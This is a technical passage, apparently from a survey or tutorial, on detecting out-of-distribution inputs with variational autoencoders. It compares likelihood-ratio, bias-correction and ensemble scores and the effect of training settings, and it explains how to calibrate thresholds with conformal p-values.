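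In their clothing model, drawing the lowest layer from the prior raises the bits per dimension from 0.420 to 0.476 for clothing and from 0.317 to 0.601 for digits. Over 784 pixels, these increases give average scores of about 30 nats for clothing and 154 for digits. The AUROC is 0.268 for the ELBO and 0.964 for the ratio, rising to 0.984 when 250 codes tighten the ratio's first term. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the same kind of model reached 0.811, and a deeper one with ten latent layers reached 0.891.

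For each OOD dataset, Havtorn and colleagues chose the k that gave the highest AUROC. This isn't possible for a deployed guard, because nobody has the anomalies in advance. The choice of k can determine whether the method works at all. The next table shows the differences between Havtorn and colleagues' average bounds for models trained on CIFAR-10, in bits per dimension.

| Model | k | Score, CIFAR-10 | Score, house numbers |
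|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 1 | 14.1 | 7.6 |
| Smaller model | 2 | 50.6 | 61.4 |
| Ten-layer model | 1 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Ten-layer model | 2 | 16.2 | 22.8 |

With k = 1, the setting that worked for clothing, house numbers look more normal than the training data in both models. With k = 2, the training data correctly look more normal. The published AUROCs of 0.811 and 0.891 both use k = 2, so an engineer who has to guess the layer should not expect to match these results, which depend on choosing it well.

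For practical use, Havtorn and colleagues suggest computing the ratio for every k and flagging an input if any value differs significantly from those of in-distribution data. They did not use this rule to obtain their reported AUROCs. The rule also gives each normal input several chances to be flagged by mistake, so each ratio needs a stricter threshold. In 2022, Li and colleagues introduced an adaptive ratio that combines several layers instead of picking one.

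Layer sizes matter too. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, kept the total number of latent dimensions fixed and made each layer smaller than the one below it by a constant factor. With 32 dimensions in three layers, for example, a factor of 0.75 gives layers of 14, 10 and 8. The best factor was 0.75 for clothing, 0.5 for handwritten digits and 0.25 for CIFAR-10. Williamson and colleagues also chose the factor by its results on OOD data. But for a given training set, one factor was best on nearly all the OOD sets they tried, so an engineer might be able to choose it with stand-in anomalies.

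The ratio relies on anomalies differing from normal data in content. Havtorn and colleagues expect it to fail when the difference lies in low-level statistics, as with a new kind of sensor noise. It can also reduce accuracy where the likelihood already works. For a model trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, the ELBO reached 0.992 and the ratio 0.939.

The ratio takes less computing time than regret. For a model with L layers, it needs L − 1 passes through the networks and no training per input, and it can process images in batches. Training the model takes longer than scoring, at about a week on a single consumer graphics card for the ten-layer version and two days for the smaller one.

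### Correcting for brightness and contrast

With a Bernoulli decoder, brightness changes an image's likelihood even if the reconstruction is perfect. Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues (2022), in *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*, remove this effect by subtracting the log-probability that the image would get if the decoder reproduced it exactly:

$$\log p_c(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x\,|\,\hat{x}=x)$$

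The second term depends only on the pixel values and the type of decoder, so computing it requires no retraining. For a Gaussian decoder with a fixed variance, the term is the same for every image, so the correction does not change how the images rank.

A decoder that returns a separate probability for each of the 256 brightness levels has no such bias in theory, since a perfect one could give any level a probability of 1. In practice, Chauhan and colleagues found that the decoder was confident about pixels near black or white and spread its probability more widely for greys. Over the training images, they measured the average probability it gave to the correct level, for each level and colour channel. For each pixel of a new image, the guard looks up the logarithms of these averages and subtracts them from the image's log-likelihood.

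Contrast causes a separate bias, which Chauhan and colleagues reduce by rescaling every image before training and testing:

$$x_i' = \min\Big(1,\;\max\Big(0,\;\frac{x_i - P_5}{P_{95}-P_5}\Big)\Big)$$

P₅ and P₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the image's own pixel values. If these are 0.4 and 0.6, a pixel at 0.45 becomes 0.25.

With both steps, a VAE trained on clothing separated digits from clothing perfectly. For a VAE trained on faces, the AUROCs on four other image collections rose from 0.47–0.79 to 0.85–0.88. All results are averages over six training runs, which makes them steadier than most in this field. The score needs only one pass through the VAE and was 50 to 100 times faster to compute than likelihood regret.

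The method did poorly on CIFAR-10. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that it suits images in which objects always appear in about the same place, such as faces, traffic signs or medical scans. CIFAR-10 shows animals and vehicles in many positions, so a VAE can't learn where each feature belongs.

Contrast stretching partly restores the contrast lost to fog or failing light, so the guard may miss the changes it was installed to detect. It also fails on a completely uniform image, such as one from a covered camera, because P₉₅ equals P₅ and the formula divides by zero. Checking the original contrast separately before rescaling solves both problems.

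### Changing the prior or keeping the parts separate

The KL term compares each code with a standard Gaussian, but the codes of real training data rarely fill that distribution evenly. In *Resultant*, Li and colleagues replace the prior after training with a distribution fitted to the training codes, which they call a post-hoc prior:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,\hat{q}(z)\big)$$

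Suppose the training codes form two equal clusters around −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. Under the standard Gaussian, a code of 0 is more probable than a code of 1 by 0.5 nats, but under the fitted distribution it is less probable by 4.9 nats. Using the fitted distribution could therefore catch inputs like the blend of the digits 0 and 1 that fooled both the reconstruction error and the ordinary latent score. In the linear example, the codes already follow the prior, so replacing it with the fitted distribution would have no effect. The full *Resultant* method adds a correction based on a compressor, which again raises the question of which compressor to use.

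Huang, He and Lui (2024), in *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood*, object to adding the parts of the likelihood together at all, because an unusual value in one part can cancel an unusual value in another. In the linear example, an input at 1.12 in the direction with variance 0.25 and at 0 elsewhere has a squared error of 1.25, more than twice the normal average of 0.56. Half its squared latent mean is 0, compared with an average of 0.69. The two deviations cancel, so the ELBO is exactly average.

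The likelihood-path principle of Huang and colleagues is to keep the means and variances that the encoder and decoder return, from which the VAE computes the likelihood. The guard reduces these to a few numbers, such as the length of the latent mean and the reconstruction error, and fits a simple second model to their values on normal data. They report better results than any other VAE-based method, using the same small VAE as Xiao and colleagues. The guard already computes these numbers, so the approach takes little extra work to try.

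### Ensembles and batches

Separately trained models tend to disagree more about unfamiliar inputs. The Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), which Choi and colleagues adapted for this purpose, penalises an input for such disagreement:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

Here θ ranges over the models in the ensemble, usually five, and a low value suggests that the input is out of distribution. Dividing the log-likelihoods by the number of pixels can change the ranking, because it shrinks the variance much more than the mean.

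The results are hard to reconcile. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, Havtorn and colleagues collected figures of 1.000 with Glow and 0.628 with PixelCNN, and a newer flow reached only 0.332. For VAEs, they list 0.766 on clothing against digits. Five times as much training is a lot for such an uncertain benefit.

A Bayesian VAE learns a distribution over network weights, so sampling those weights gives an ensemble without separate training runs. Yong and colleagues tried a similar approach in 2020 with a Bayesian autoencoder, scoring inputs by the likelihood and its variance. Chauhan and colleagues note that this approach did not work well on natural images.

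When a fault lasts for a while, the guard can test whether the average likelihood of many inputs is typical. Large batches make this test sensitive even to differences that don't matter. Suppose slight overfitting makes held-out data score 0.1 nats lower than the training data in the linear example. That difference is about a tenth of a standard deviation for a single input but about three standard deviations for an average over 1,000 inputs, so the guard would flag most normal batches if it used the training average as its reference.

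A batch test therefore needs a reference average from held-out data, and the batch should be no larger than necessary for the required sensitivity. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, need no held-out data because they use a probabilistic circuit, a density model whose structure lets them calculate the reference values for their own batch test exactly, which a VAE doesn't allow.

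### Recent comparisons

*The Signal in the Noise* contains the latest comparison of several of these scores, using a flow instead of a VAE. The comparison includes single-input typicality, the distance of an input's log-likelihood from the training average. The table gives AUROCs.

| Training set → unfamiliar set | Likelihood | Typicality | PNG complexity | WAIC | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
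| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 → faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.671 |
| House numbers → CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Faces → CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.910 |
| Faces → house numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.986 |

The PNG complexity correction does worse than the uncorrected likelihood for models trained on faces. This was unknown for years because the original tests of the method didn't include such models.

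The new method turns an image into a code with as many values as the image. For a normal image, these values should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The guard flags the image if the values don't fit that Gaussian or are correlated with one another. A VAE can't use this test unchanged because its code may have only 32 values, too few for a sensitive test on one image, and its encoder can give an unfamiliar image an ordinary code.

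Even the new method reaches an AUROC of only 0.671 when CIFAR-10 is the normal data and faces are unfamiliar. Image size may explain why some other methods appear to do better. According to *The Signal in the Noise*, an earlier diffusion-based method's AUROC on this pair fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when the testers shrank the larger face images instead of enlarging the CIFAR-10 images. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images had blurred them, and the method had probably been detecting the blur.

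### Choosing a score

Kim and colleagues found that the reversal is rare in tabular data, so a correction there is more likely to worsen detection than improve it, and the plain likelihood is still the first choice.

For images from a fixed camera, or of objects in a standard position, the intensity and contrast corrections by Chauhan and colleagues are a good start because they need only one pass through the VAE. If the expected faults include fog, darkness or a dirty lens, the guard should either include the separate contrast check or leave out the contrast stretching.

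For varied photographs, the choice depends mostly on the time available. At 0.3 seconds per image, regret is fast enough for medical images or uploaded files but not for every frame of a car's camera. A faster alternative is to use PNG complexity and the plain likelihood together, each with its own threshold. In the results of Xiao and colleagues, the likelihood separates noise perfectly, which PNG complexity fails to do. PNG complexity detects the simple images that the likelihood misses, but neither detects faces or scenes well.

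If the expected anomalies have familiar textures but new content, the layer ratio is the natural candidate, provided that the builder is able to use a hierarchical VAE and tests the rule that checks every k. If they are more likely to be noise or sensor faults, a simpler score is safer.

The reversal also occurs in long signals. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that a generative model of brain recordings gave its highest likelihoods to completely flat segments. Recordings altered by resampling also scored higher than normal ones. Regret and the likelihood-path statistics are the easiest corrections to try because they don't require a compressor suited to such data. Their published tests, however, are on images. For a sensor that can stay faulty for minutes, a batch test on held-out averages is also useful.

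For any dataset, the engineer should record both the plain likelihood and the corrected score, and compare them on stand-in anomalies, some simpler than the normal data and some more complex. If the corrected score detects the simpler anomalies better than the plain likelihood does but the more complex ones worse, the engineer should use both scores, each with its own threshold.

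## How training choices change detection

Keeping a VAE's latent code informative can improve or worsen detection, depending on the score used. KL warm-up and free bits were developed to improve likelihoods and latent codes, and most tests of them didn't measure detection. But a few studies have trained VAEs in several ways and compared how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs.

### Brain scans: better reconstruction, worse detection

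In *Mitigating the Reconstruction-Detection Trade-off in VAE-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026) trained VAEs on 545 PET scans of healthy brains. These three-dimensional images show how much sugar each part of the brain takes up, and Alzheimer's disease lowers the uptake in certain regions. Ideally, the VAE reconstructs a diseased brain as a healthy one, so that the difference between scan and reconstruction shows where the disease has had an effect.

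To have a known correct answer for every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel), the researchers artificially lowered the uptake in healthy scans, at two levels of severity. They could then compare the reconstruction of each altered scan with the healthy original. They also mapped each scan's reconstruction errors, scaling the error at each voxel by how much it varies among healthy scans. They scored these maps by average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds.

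One study first trained 12 models, one for each combination of beta (0.1, 1, 10 or 100) and number of latent dimensions (20, 64 or 256). It trained each model five times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights, among other things. Models with a low beta and many latent dimensions reconstructed healthy scans best and detected the simulated disease worst.

The next table gives later results with 64 latent dimensions. Errors are in thousandths, and average precision (AP) is in percent.

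| Training | Error, healthy scans | Error, altered scans against healthy originals | AP, milder | AP, more severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta = 1 | 1.14 | 1.66 | 48 | 79 |
| Beta = 10 | 1.18 | 1.67 | 51 | 81 |
| Beta = 30 | 1.24 | 1.70 | 53 | 80 |
| Beta = 50 | 1.26 | 1.72 | 56 | 82 |
| Cyclical, maximum 30 | 1.20 | 1.61 | 56 | 83 |
| Cyclical, maximum 50 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 56 | 83 |
| Sparse VAE | 1.20 | 1.57 | 56 | 85 |

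An engineer who picked the model with the lowest error on healthy scans would get the worst detector in the table.

Senellart and colleagues also measure how healthy the reconstructions look by dividing the error on altered scans by the error on healthy ones. This ratio improves from 1.48 to 1.37 as the fixed beta rises from 1 to 50, but only because the error grows proportionally faster on healthy scans than on altered ones. The gain in average precision is better evidence for a high beta.

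The cyclical schedule raised beta from zero to its maximum three times in 100 epochs. With a maximum of 30, it increased average precision from 53 to 56 and reduced the healthy error from 1.24 to 1.20. A lower average beta can't explain both changes, since a fixed beta of 10 gave an average precision of only 51. With five runs per setting, the gain in precision is about two standard errors, so it is only suggestive. With a maximum of 50, the cycles improved the reconstructions but left average precision on the milder disease at 56.

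### Why a loose code can hide a fault

The linear example can reproduce this trade-off if the inputs also contain fine detail that the code is too small to represent. Suppose the code has three dimensions, v is 0.5, and the extra detail adds 0.5 to every input's squared error. The faulty input again lies at 1.5 in the direction with variance 0.25.

| Beta | Squared error, faulty input | Average squared error, normal inputs |
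|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 2.75 | 5.75 |

At beta = 0.1, the model reproduces 80% of the fault, and the remaining error is hard to distinguish from the detail it can't reconstruct in any input. At beta = 1, the model doesn't encode the faulty direction, so the whole fault stays in the error. Raising beta further only increases the error on normal inputs, and after full collapse the average normal input scores higher than the faulty one.

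Without the extra detail, the looser model would do better, because its errors on normal inputs would shrink more than its error on the fault. The trade-off therefore depends on how much of the error on normal inputs remains regardless of the settings. Most of it remained in the brain scans, where lowering beta from 50 to 1 reduced this error by only about 10%.

### The Sparse VAE, random seeds and real patients

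The Sparse VAE gave the best detection in the brain-scan experiment. Its encoder's variance in each latent dimension is αμ², with α learned, so the noise grows with the mean. A larger α lowers the KL term, so dimensions that contribute little to the reconstruction become noisy, and the decoder learns to rely on them less. Senellart and colleagues initialized ln α at −3, which makes the noise's standard deviation about 22% of the mean.

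They also trained the model with a beta of 10 from 30 seeds and compared the codes of healthy and altered scans. The distance between these two groups was at least ten times the distance between two groups of healthy codes. The runs with the smallest distance between healthy and altered codes produced the healthiest reconstructions. This fits Zhou's condition that an unfamiliar input's code should lie where the decoder has learned to produce normal outputs. A guard that scores the code itself needs a large distance instead, because it can only detect altered scans whose codes differ from healthy ones.

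Across the 30 seeds, average precision had a standard deviation of 3.3 points for the model with a beta of 10 and 2.0 points for the Sparse VAE. With a spread of 3.3 points, an engineer would need about ten runs per setting for a 3-point gain to equal two standard errors, so a difference of that size between two single runs could easily be due to the choice of seeds.

The differences between models disappeared on real patients. Senellart and colleagues scored scans from 50 healthy people and 50 people with Alzheimer's disease by the scaled error averaged over each whole scan, and every model had an AUROC of about 0.81. The test was small, and averaging may have hidden local improvements. But most guards also reduce each input to one number, so this result is more relevant to them than the gains on the maps.

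Senellart and colleagues write that a larger beta prevents "posterior collapse", but they use the term for the opposite state, in which the encoder's variance goes to zero.

### When the upper layers carry no information

The evidence that preventing collapse helps detection is stronger for hierarchical VAEs. To compute their layer ratio, Havtorn and colleagues keep an input's codes in the upper layers and draw the lower ones from the prior. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with An Adaptive Likelihood Ratio on Informative Hierarchical VAE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains why this fails if the upper layers have collapsed. The upper codes then carry no information about the input, so drawing the rest from the prior produces the same kind of image for every input. A familiar image, such as a shoe, gets a high score along with the unfamiliar ones, and the ratio can no longer separate them.

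In a five-layer VAE trained on clothing, keeping only the top one or two layers made the reconstructions of clothing and handwritten digits look almost the same, and most resembled T-shirts. With the top four or five layers, the model reconstructed both kinds of image well. Keeping the top three was the only setting that turned digits into clothing while leaving the clothing recognisable.

Their remedy changes the reconstruction term. For a model with L layers, the new objective is

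$$J = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\mathbb{E}_{q(z_{>k}|x)\,p(z_{\le k}|z_{>k})}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The term with k = 0 is the ordinary reconstruction term. In the others, the model must reconstruct the input after drawing its lowest k layers from the prior. With three layers, a third of the reconstruction term depends on the top layer alone, so the objective strongly penalizes the collapse of that layer. The objective is still a lower bound on the log-likelihood, because each of the L reconstruction terms minus the full KL term is a lower bound, and so is the average of these L bounds.

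Li and colleagues compared several three-layer models using the same detection score. The first column of AUROCs below is for a network trained with the ordinary objective, and the second is for the same network structure trained with the new one. The third is for BIVA, a hierarchical VAE whose encoder passes information both up and down the layers.

| Training set → unfamiliar set | Ordinary objective | New objective | BIVA |
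|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing → Japanese characters | 0.864 | 0.950 | 0.865 |
| Clothing → printed letters | 0.853 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 → celebrity faces | 0.398 | 0.721 | 0.705 |
| CIFAR-10 → places | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.601 |
| CIFAR-10 → flowers | 0.452 | 0.634 | 0.619 |
| CIFAR-10 → a second set of faces | 0.425 | 0.830 | 0.752 |

The new objective corrected a reversed ranking for all four CIFAR-10 pairs. The results for places and flowers are still poor, and BIVA did nearly as well on most pairs without it.

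It is less certain that reduced collapse caused the improvement. Li and colleagues judge collapse partly from reconstructions and partly from the detection results, but using the detection results is circular because they are what reduced collapse is supposed to explain. Measuring each layer's KL term and mutual information before and after the change would give more direct evidence.

### A ratio that weights the layers

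The score in that comparison also removes the need to choose k. Li and colleagues add up the increases in the layer ratio from one value of k to the next, and weight each increase by how much the reconstruction deteriorates at that step:

$$\mathrm{LLR}_{\mathrm{ada}}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\frac{\log p(x|z_{>k})}{\log p(x|z_{>k-1})}\,\big(\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x) - \mathrm{LLR}^{>k-1}(x)\big)$$

Suppose an input's log-probability is −200 when the decoder has all the codes, −220 without the lowest layer and −660 without the lowest two. The weights are then 220/200 = 1.1 and 660/220 = 3, so removing the second layer counts for more.

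A three-layer model trained on CIFAR-10 with the new objective and tested on house numbers had an AUROC of 0.499 using the likelihood, 0.684 using the ratio with k = 1 and 0.930 with k = 2. The adaptive ratio, which doesn't require choosing k, reached 0.926. The choice of k mattered less in a five-layer model, where every fixed k gave an AUROC between 0.927 and 0.958 and the adaptive ratio gave 0.942.

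The weights only make sense if the log-probabilities are negative, as they always are when pixels are black and white or have a fixed number of brightness levels. A Gaussian decoder returns a density, whose logarithm can be zero or positive, so a weight could become very large or change sign. A guard with such a decoder needs another way to measure how much the reconstruction worsens.

### Dividing the latent dimensions among layers

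The sizes of the layers also affect how much information reaches the top layer. Williamson and colleagues divided 228 latent dimensions among three layers in several ways and trained each model on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROCs and standard deviations for the layer ratio.

| Layer sizes, lowest to highest | House numbers | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| 202, 20, 2 | 0.310 ± 0.033 | 0.704 ± 0.017 |
| 170, 43, 11 | 0.880 ± 0.059 | 0.965 ± 0.013 |
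| 128, 64, 32 | 0.873 ± 0.127 | 0.931 ± 0.014 |
| 97, 73, 54 | 0.846 ± 0.085 | 0.858 ± 0.048 |
| 70, 77, 77 | 0.682 ± 0.322 | 0.851 ± 0.107 |
| 42, 91, 91 | 0.287 ± 0.021 | 0.733 ± 0.012 |
| 91, 42, 91 | 0.871 ± 0.014 | 0.823 ± 0.019 |

The model with only two dimensions at the top reversed the ranking of house numbers. The models in the next three rows scored too closely on house numbers to separate, given the standard deviations, but the model with 11 dimensions at the top did best on faces. Steadily shrinking layers aren't essential for house numbers, since the last model did about as well with a narrow layer in the middle.

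Williamson and colleagues also made a rough estimate of the mutual information between the input and the top layer, using the ELBO in place of the log-likelihood. The estimate was lowest when each layer had a tenth of the dimensions of the one below, and detection was also worst there among the models whose layers shrink toward the top. The estimate kept rising as they made the top layer larger, but detection on CIFAR-10 was best when each layer had a quarter of the dimensions of the one below. More information at the top helps only up to a point, perhaps because a large top layer also stores details that unfamiliar images share.

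Testing several layouts is expensive. Each CIFAR-10 model took more than 200 hours to train on one graphics card.

### Beta does not repair the likelihood

Changing beta does little to improve a guard that scores inputs by plain likelihood. Xiao and colleagues trained VAEs on CIFAR-10 and tested whether the likelihood could detect images of house numbers.

| Beta | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
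| AUROC | 0.189 | 0.171 | 0.194 | 0.153 |

The reversal persisted when beta changed by a factor of 100. It also persisted when the network had between a quarter and four times the usual number of channels, with the AUROC staying between 0.176 and 0.203. For a VAE trained on clothing and tested on digits, the AUROC stayed between 0.154 and 0.231 across the same values of beta.

This fits the failure of the single Gaussian that Wang and colleagues fitted to the pixels, which has no latent code to improve.

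### Stopping training early

Early stopping is another way to keep a model from reconstructing too well. Senellart and colleagues cite a 2025 brain MRI study by Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim, in which models from the beginning of training reconstructed worse than fully trained ones but detected anomalies better. Training time involves the same trade-off as beta, the KL weight.

The evidence is weaker for likelihood scores. Nalisnick and colleagues found that stopping early did not remove the reversal in Glow. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, report that partly trained Glow models often detect unfamiliar images as well as fully trained ones or better, but they mostly used a score other than likelihood. They measured how strongly a new image would change each layer's weights in one training step, then checked whether these values were typical of familiar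 images.

The table compares an early checkpoint with the model after all 250 epochs, scoring one image at a time.

| Training set → unfamiliar set | Early checkpoint | AUROC, early | AUROC, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers → CIFAR-10 | Epoch 10 | 0.977 | 0.924 |
| House numbers → ImageNet | Epoch 10 | 0.983 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | Epoch 100 | 0.865 | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-10 → faces | Epoch 100 | 0.541 | 0.414 |
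| CIFAR-10 → ImageNet | Epoch 100 | 0.589 | 0.700 |
| ImageNet → house numbers | Epoch 40 | 0.895 | 0.999 |

Stopping early can also do harm, as the last two rows show. Montazeran and Köthe considered ten early checkpoints and apparently chose among them by their results on unfamiliar images, which biases the comparison in favor of the early models. Their one example for the likelihood is a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on traffic signs, whose AUROC was 0.631 after 50 epochs and 0.550 at the end of training. The gain from stopping early is small, and the ranking wasn't reversed for this pair, so the result doesn't contradict Nalisnick and colleagues.

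These results don't carry over directly to a VAE trained with warm-up. If training stops during the ramp, beta is still low, so the KL term constrains the latent code less than it would at the end of training. An early checkpoint may therefore reproduce faults better than the final model rather than worse.

### Changing the prior

A different prior can make collapse impossible without improving detection. Floto, Kremer and Nica (2021), in *Exponentially Tilted Gaussian Prior for Variational Autoencoder*, replaced the standard Gaussian with

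$$p(z) \propto e^{\tau\|z\|}\,e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|z\|^2} \;\propto\; e^{-\frac{1}{2}(\|z\|-\tau)^2}$$

This density is highest on a sphere of radius τ around the origin. The encoder still returns a Gaussian with variance fixed at 1, which can never match the prior, so the KL term is always positive. The KL term depends only on the mean's distance from the origin, so the encoder can put different images at different places on the sphere without increasing it. As with the delta-VAE, a positive KL term doesn't guarantee an informative code.

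The next table gives AUROCs for VAEs trained on CIFAR-10. The score is the negative ELBO for VAEs with the tilted prior and a tighter likelihood estimate for those with the standard prior.

| Unfamiliar images | Standard prior | Tilted prior |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.797 |
| Clothing | 0.032 | 0.688 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.845 | 0.933 |
| Faces | 0.693 | 0.877 |
| House numbers | 0.204 | 0.143 |
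| Single-colour images | 0.016 | 0.000 |

The tilted prior did much better on digits and clothing but slightly worse on house numbers, where the ranking stayed reversed. Floto and colleagues note that their method fails when the unfamiliar images are far simpler than the training data. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the prior, because the tilted model used squared error while the standard one used a cross-entropy loss.

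Ascarate and colleagues proposed a hyperspherical VAE that gathers the codes of normal inputs in one small region of a sphere. They tested it on standard datasets and on two collections with real anomalies. One contained Mars rover pictures, with novelties such as meteorites and drill holes, and the other contained galaxies that at least 90% of volunteers had called odd. With inputs scored by their distance to the nearest training codes, the new model raised the AUROC from 0.664 to 0.764 on the Mars pictures and from 0.741 to 0.789 on the galaxies.

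The gains were smaller or absent at a practical threshold, set to accept 95% of normal images. The standard VAE missed 66% of the Mars anomalies and the new one missed 62%. For galaxies, the new VAE missed 80% of the anomalies, compared with 77% for the standard one.

When Ascarate and colleagues used the new loss, they also raised beta throughout training, so the improvement may not come from the coordinates alone. This loss replaces the KL term with penalties on averages and spreads within each batch, so it is no longer a bound on the likelihood, and a guard trained with it can't use likelihood scores.

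### Matching the code to the score

In the same experiment, Ascarate and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder, which has no KL term, alongside the standard VAE. They scored inputs to each model by reconstruction error and by distance to the nearest training codes. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model | Mars, reconstruction | Mars, code | Galaxies, reconstruction | Galaxies, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
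| Autoencoder | 0.617 | 0.681 | 0.709 | 0.754 |
| Standard VAE | 0.653 | 0.664 | 0.730 | 0.741 |

On both datasets, the VAE did better when the guard scored reconstructions, and the plain autoencoder did better when the guard scored codes. The differences are small enough that a single pair of runs could produce them by chance, but they agree with the other studies. A reconstruction score works best if the code is too restricted to represent the fault. A latent score needs a code that changes when a fault appears, and a layer ratio needs upper layers that can distinguish one normal input from another.

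In either case, reconstruction loss on normal data is a poor guide to detection performance. In the brain scans, the worst detector had the lowest loss. In a hierarchical VAE, the loss can look excellent even when the upper layers are useless, because the lowest layer is enough to reconstruct the input. To check the upper layers, the builder can encode several different normal inputs, keep their upper codes, draw the lower codes from the prior, and decode. If the results all look alike, the upper layers have probably collapsed.

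None of these studies isolates the effect of ordinary warm-up or free bits on detection. Senellart and colleagues come closest for warm-up, but they tested repeated cycles instead of a single ramp. Li and colleagues say warm-up can't solve collapse in hierarchical VAEs, but they show no test of it. Williamson and colleagues used a free-bits setting of 2 in all their models, so its effect can't be determined from their results. Both methods can keep a code informative, which latent and layer-based guards need, so there is an indirect case for using them with those guards. A permanent free-bits floor could harm a reconstruction guard, as it did in the linear example, where it made the model learn to reproduce the fault.

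An engineer can run the missing comparison for a particular guard by training the model with KL warm-up, with free bits, with both and with neither, using several seeds for each. The engineer can then add simulated faults, like the lowered uptake in the brain scans, to held-out normal inputs and measure which version detects them best with the score that the guard will use.

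## Setting the threshold, testing the guard and running it

Most of the comparisons so far rank scores by AUROC, which needs no threshold, but a working guard needs one. Its false alarm rate depends on the data the engineer uses to set that threshold.

### Choosing the threshold

The engineer first splits the normal data into three parts. The first trains the VAE, the second (the calibration set) sets the threshold, and the third checks the false alarm rate. Suppose the calibration set has 999 images and the engineer accepts false alarms on 1% of normal inputs. The threshold is then the tenth-highest calibration score. A new normal image is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten.

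This 1% is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have collected. For one particular set of n images and a target rate α, the true rate differs from the target with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}$$

With 999 images, the standard error of the false-alarm rate is 0.3 percentage points, and the true rate probably lies between 0.5% and 1.6%. With 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.1 points. The third part of the data gives a direct estimate of the rate, with a sampling error of the same form: 26 false alarms in 2,000 images mean a rate of 1.3%, give or take 0.25 points. A test of 2,000 images with no false alarms doesn't prove a rate of zero, since a true rate of 0.15% would give that result in one test out of twenty.

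These calculations assume independent images. Successive frames from one drive are nearly identical, so 2,000 frames from four drives may carry little more information than four independent observations. Holding out whole drives and comparing their false alarm rates is safer.

An overall false-alarm rate of 1% can also hide large differences between conditions. If a tenth of the normal images show night scenes, all the false alarms could occur at night, at a rate of 10%. Physicists at CMS, a large particle detector at CERN, had a similar problem when they used a VAE to search recorded collisions for unusual sprays of particles. High-mass collisions are rare, so a single threshold would have flagged many of them just for being rare. The physicists therefore let the threshold vary with the mass (Vami, 2026, *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*). A driving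 guard could likewise have separate thresholds for day and night, each with its own calibration set.

Faults in the calibration data make the threshold too high. If 2% of the calibration images contain a fault and these images have the highest scores, a threshold that flags the top 1% will miss half of all such faults. *VSCOUT* (Martinez, 2026) addresses this problem for industrial process data. It trains a VAE, removes suspicious records with several outlier detectors and a search for abrupt changes, and then continues training on the rest. Automatic cleaning can also remove rare but normal records, which would make the threshold too low, so somebody should check the removed records.

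### Conformal p-values

Instead of comparing a score with a fixed threshold, the guard can convert it into a conformal p-value:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S(x_i) \ge S(x)\}}{n+1}$$

Here S(x) is the new input's score, and the count is the number of calibration scores at least as high. If 4 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new input, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Flagging every input with p ≤ 0.01 gives the same decisions as the threshold at the tenth-highest score. Converting scores to p-values puts them on a common scale, which makes it easier to use a reconstruction error and a latent score together. With n calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so 99 images cannot give a p-value below 0.01.

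If the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the probability that a normal input gets p ≤ α is at most α. This guarantee holds whichever score is used and however badly the VAE fits the data.

The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the guard detects anomalies. A guard that scored inputs at random would also satisfy it, and would detect 1% of anomalies. A likelihood score that assigns higher values to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs could keep to 1% false alarms on the photographs and still let nearly every house number through.

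Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. An engineer with an unlucky set will get too many false alarms for as long as the guard uses it. The paper also constructs more cautious p-values, which are valid for the engineer's own calibration set with a probability chosen in advance. With these, the guard may detect fewer anomalies.

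### Why most flags can be false

Suppose one input in 1,000 is OOD, and the guard flags 95% of OOD inputs and 1% of normal ones. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and the guard flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 normal inputs. Of the 1,094 flags, 95, or about 9%, are correct.

Better detection would hardly change this, because even detecting every anomaly would leave the share of correct flags at 9%. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 49% if the detection rate stayed the same, but a stricter threshold usually misses more anomalies.

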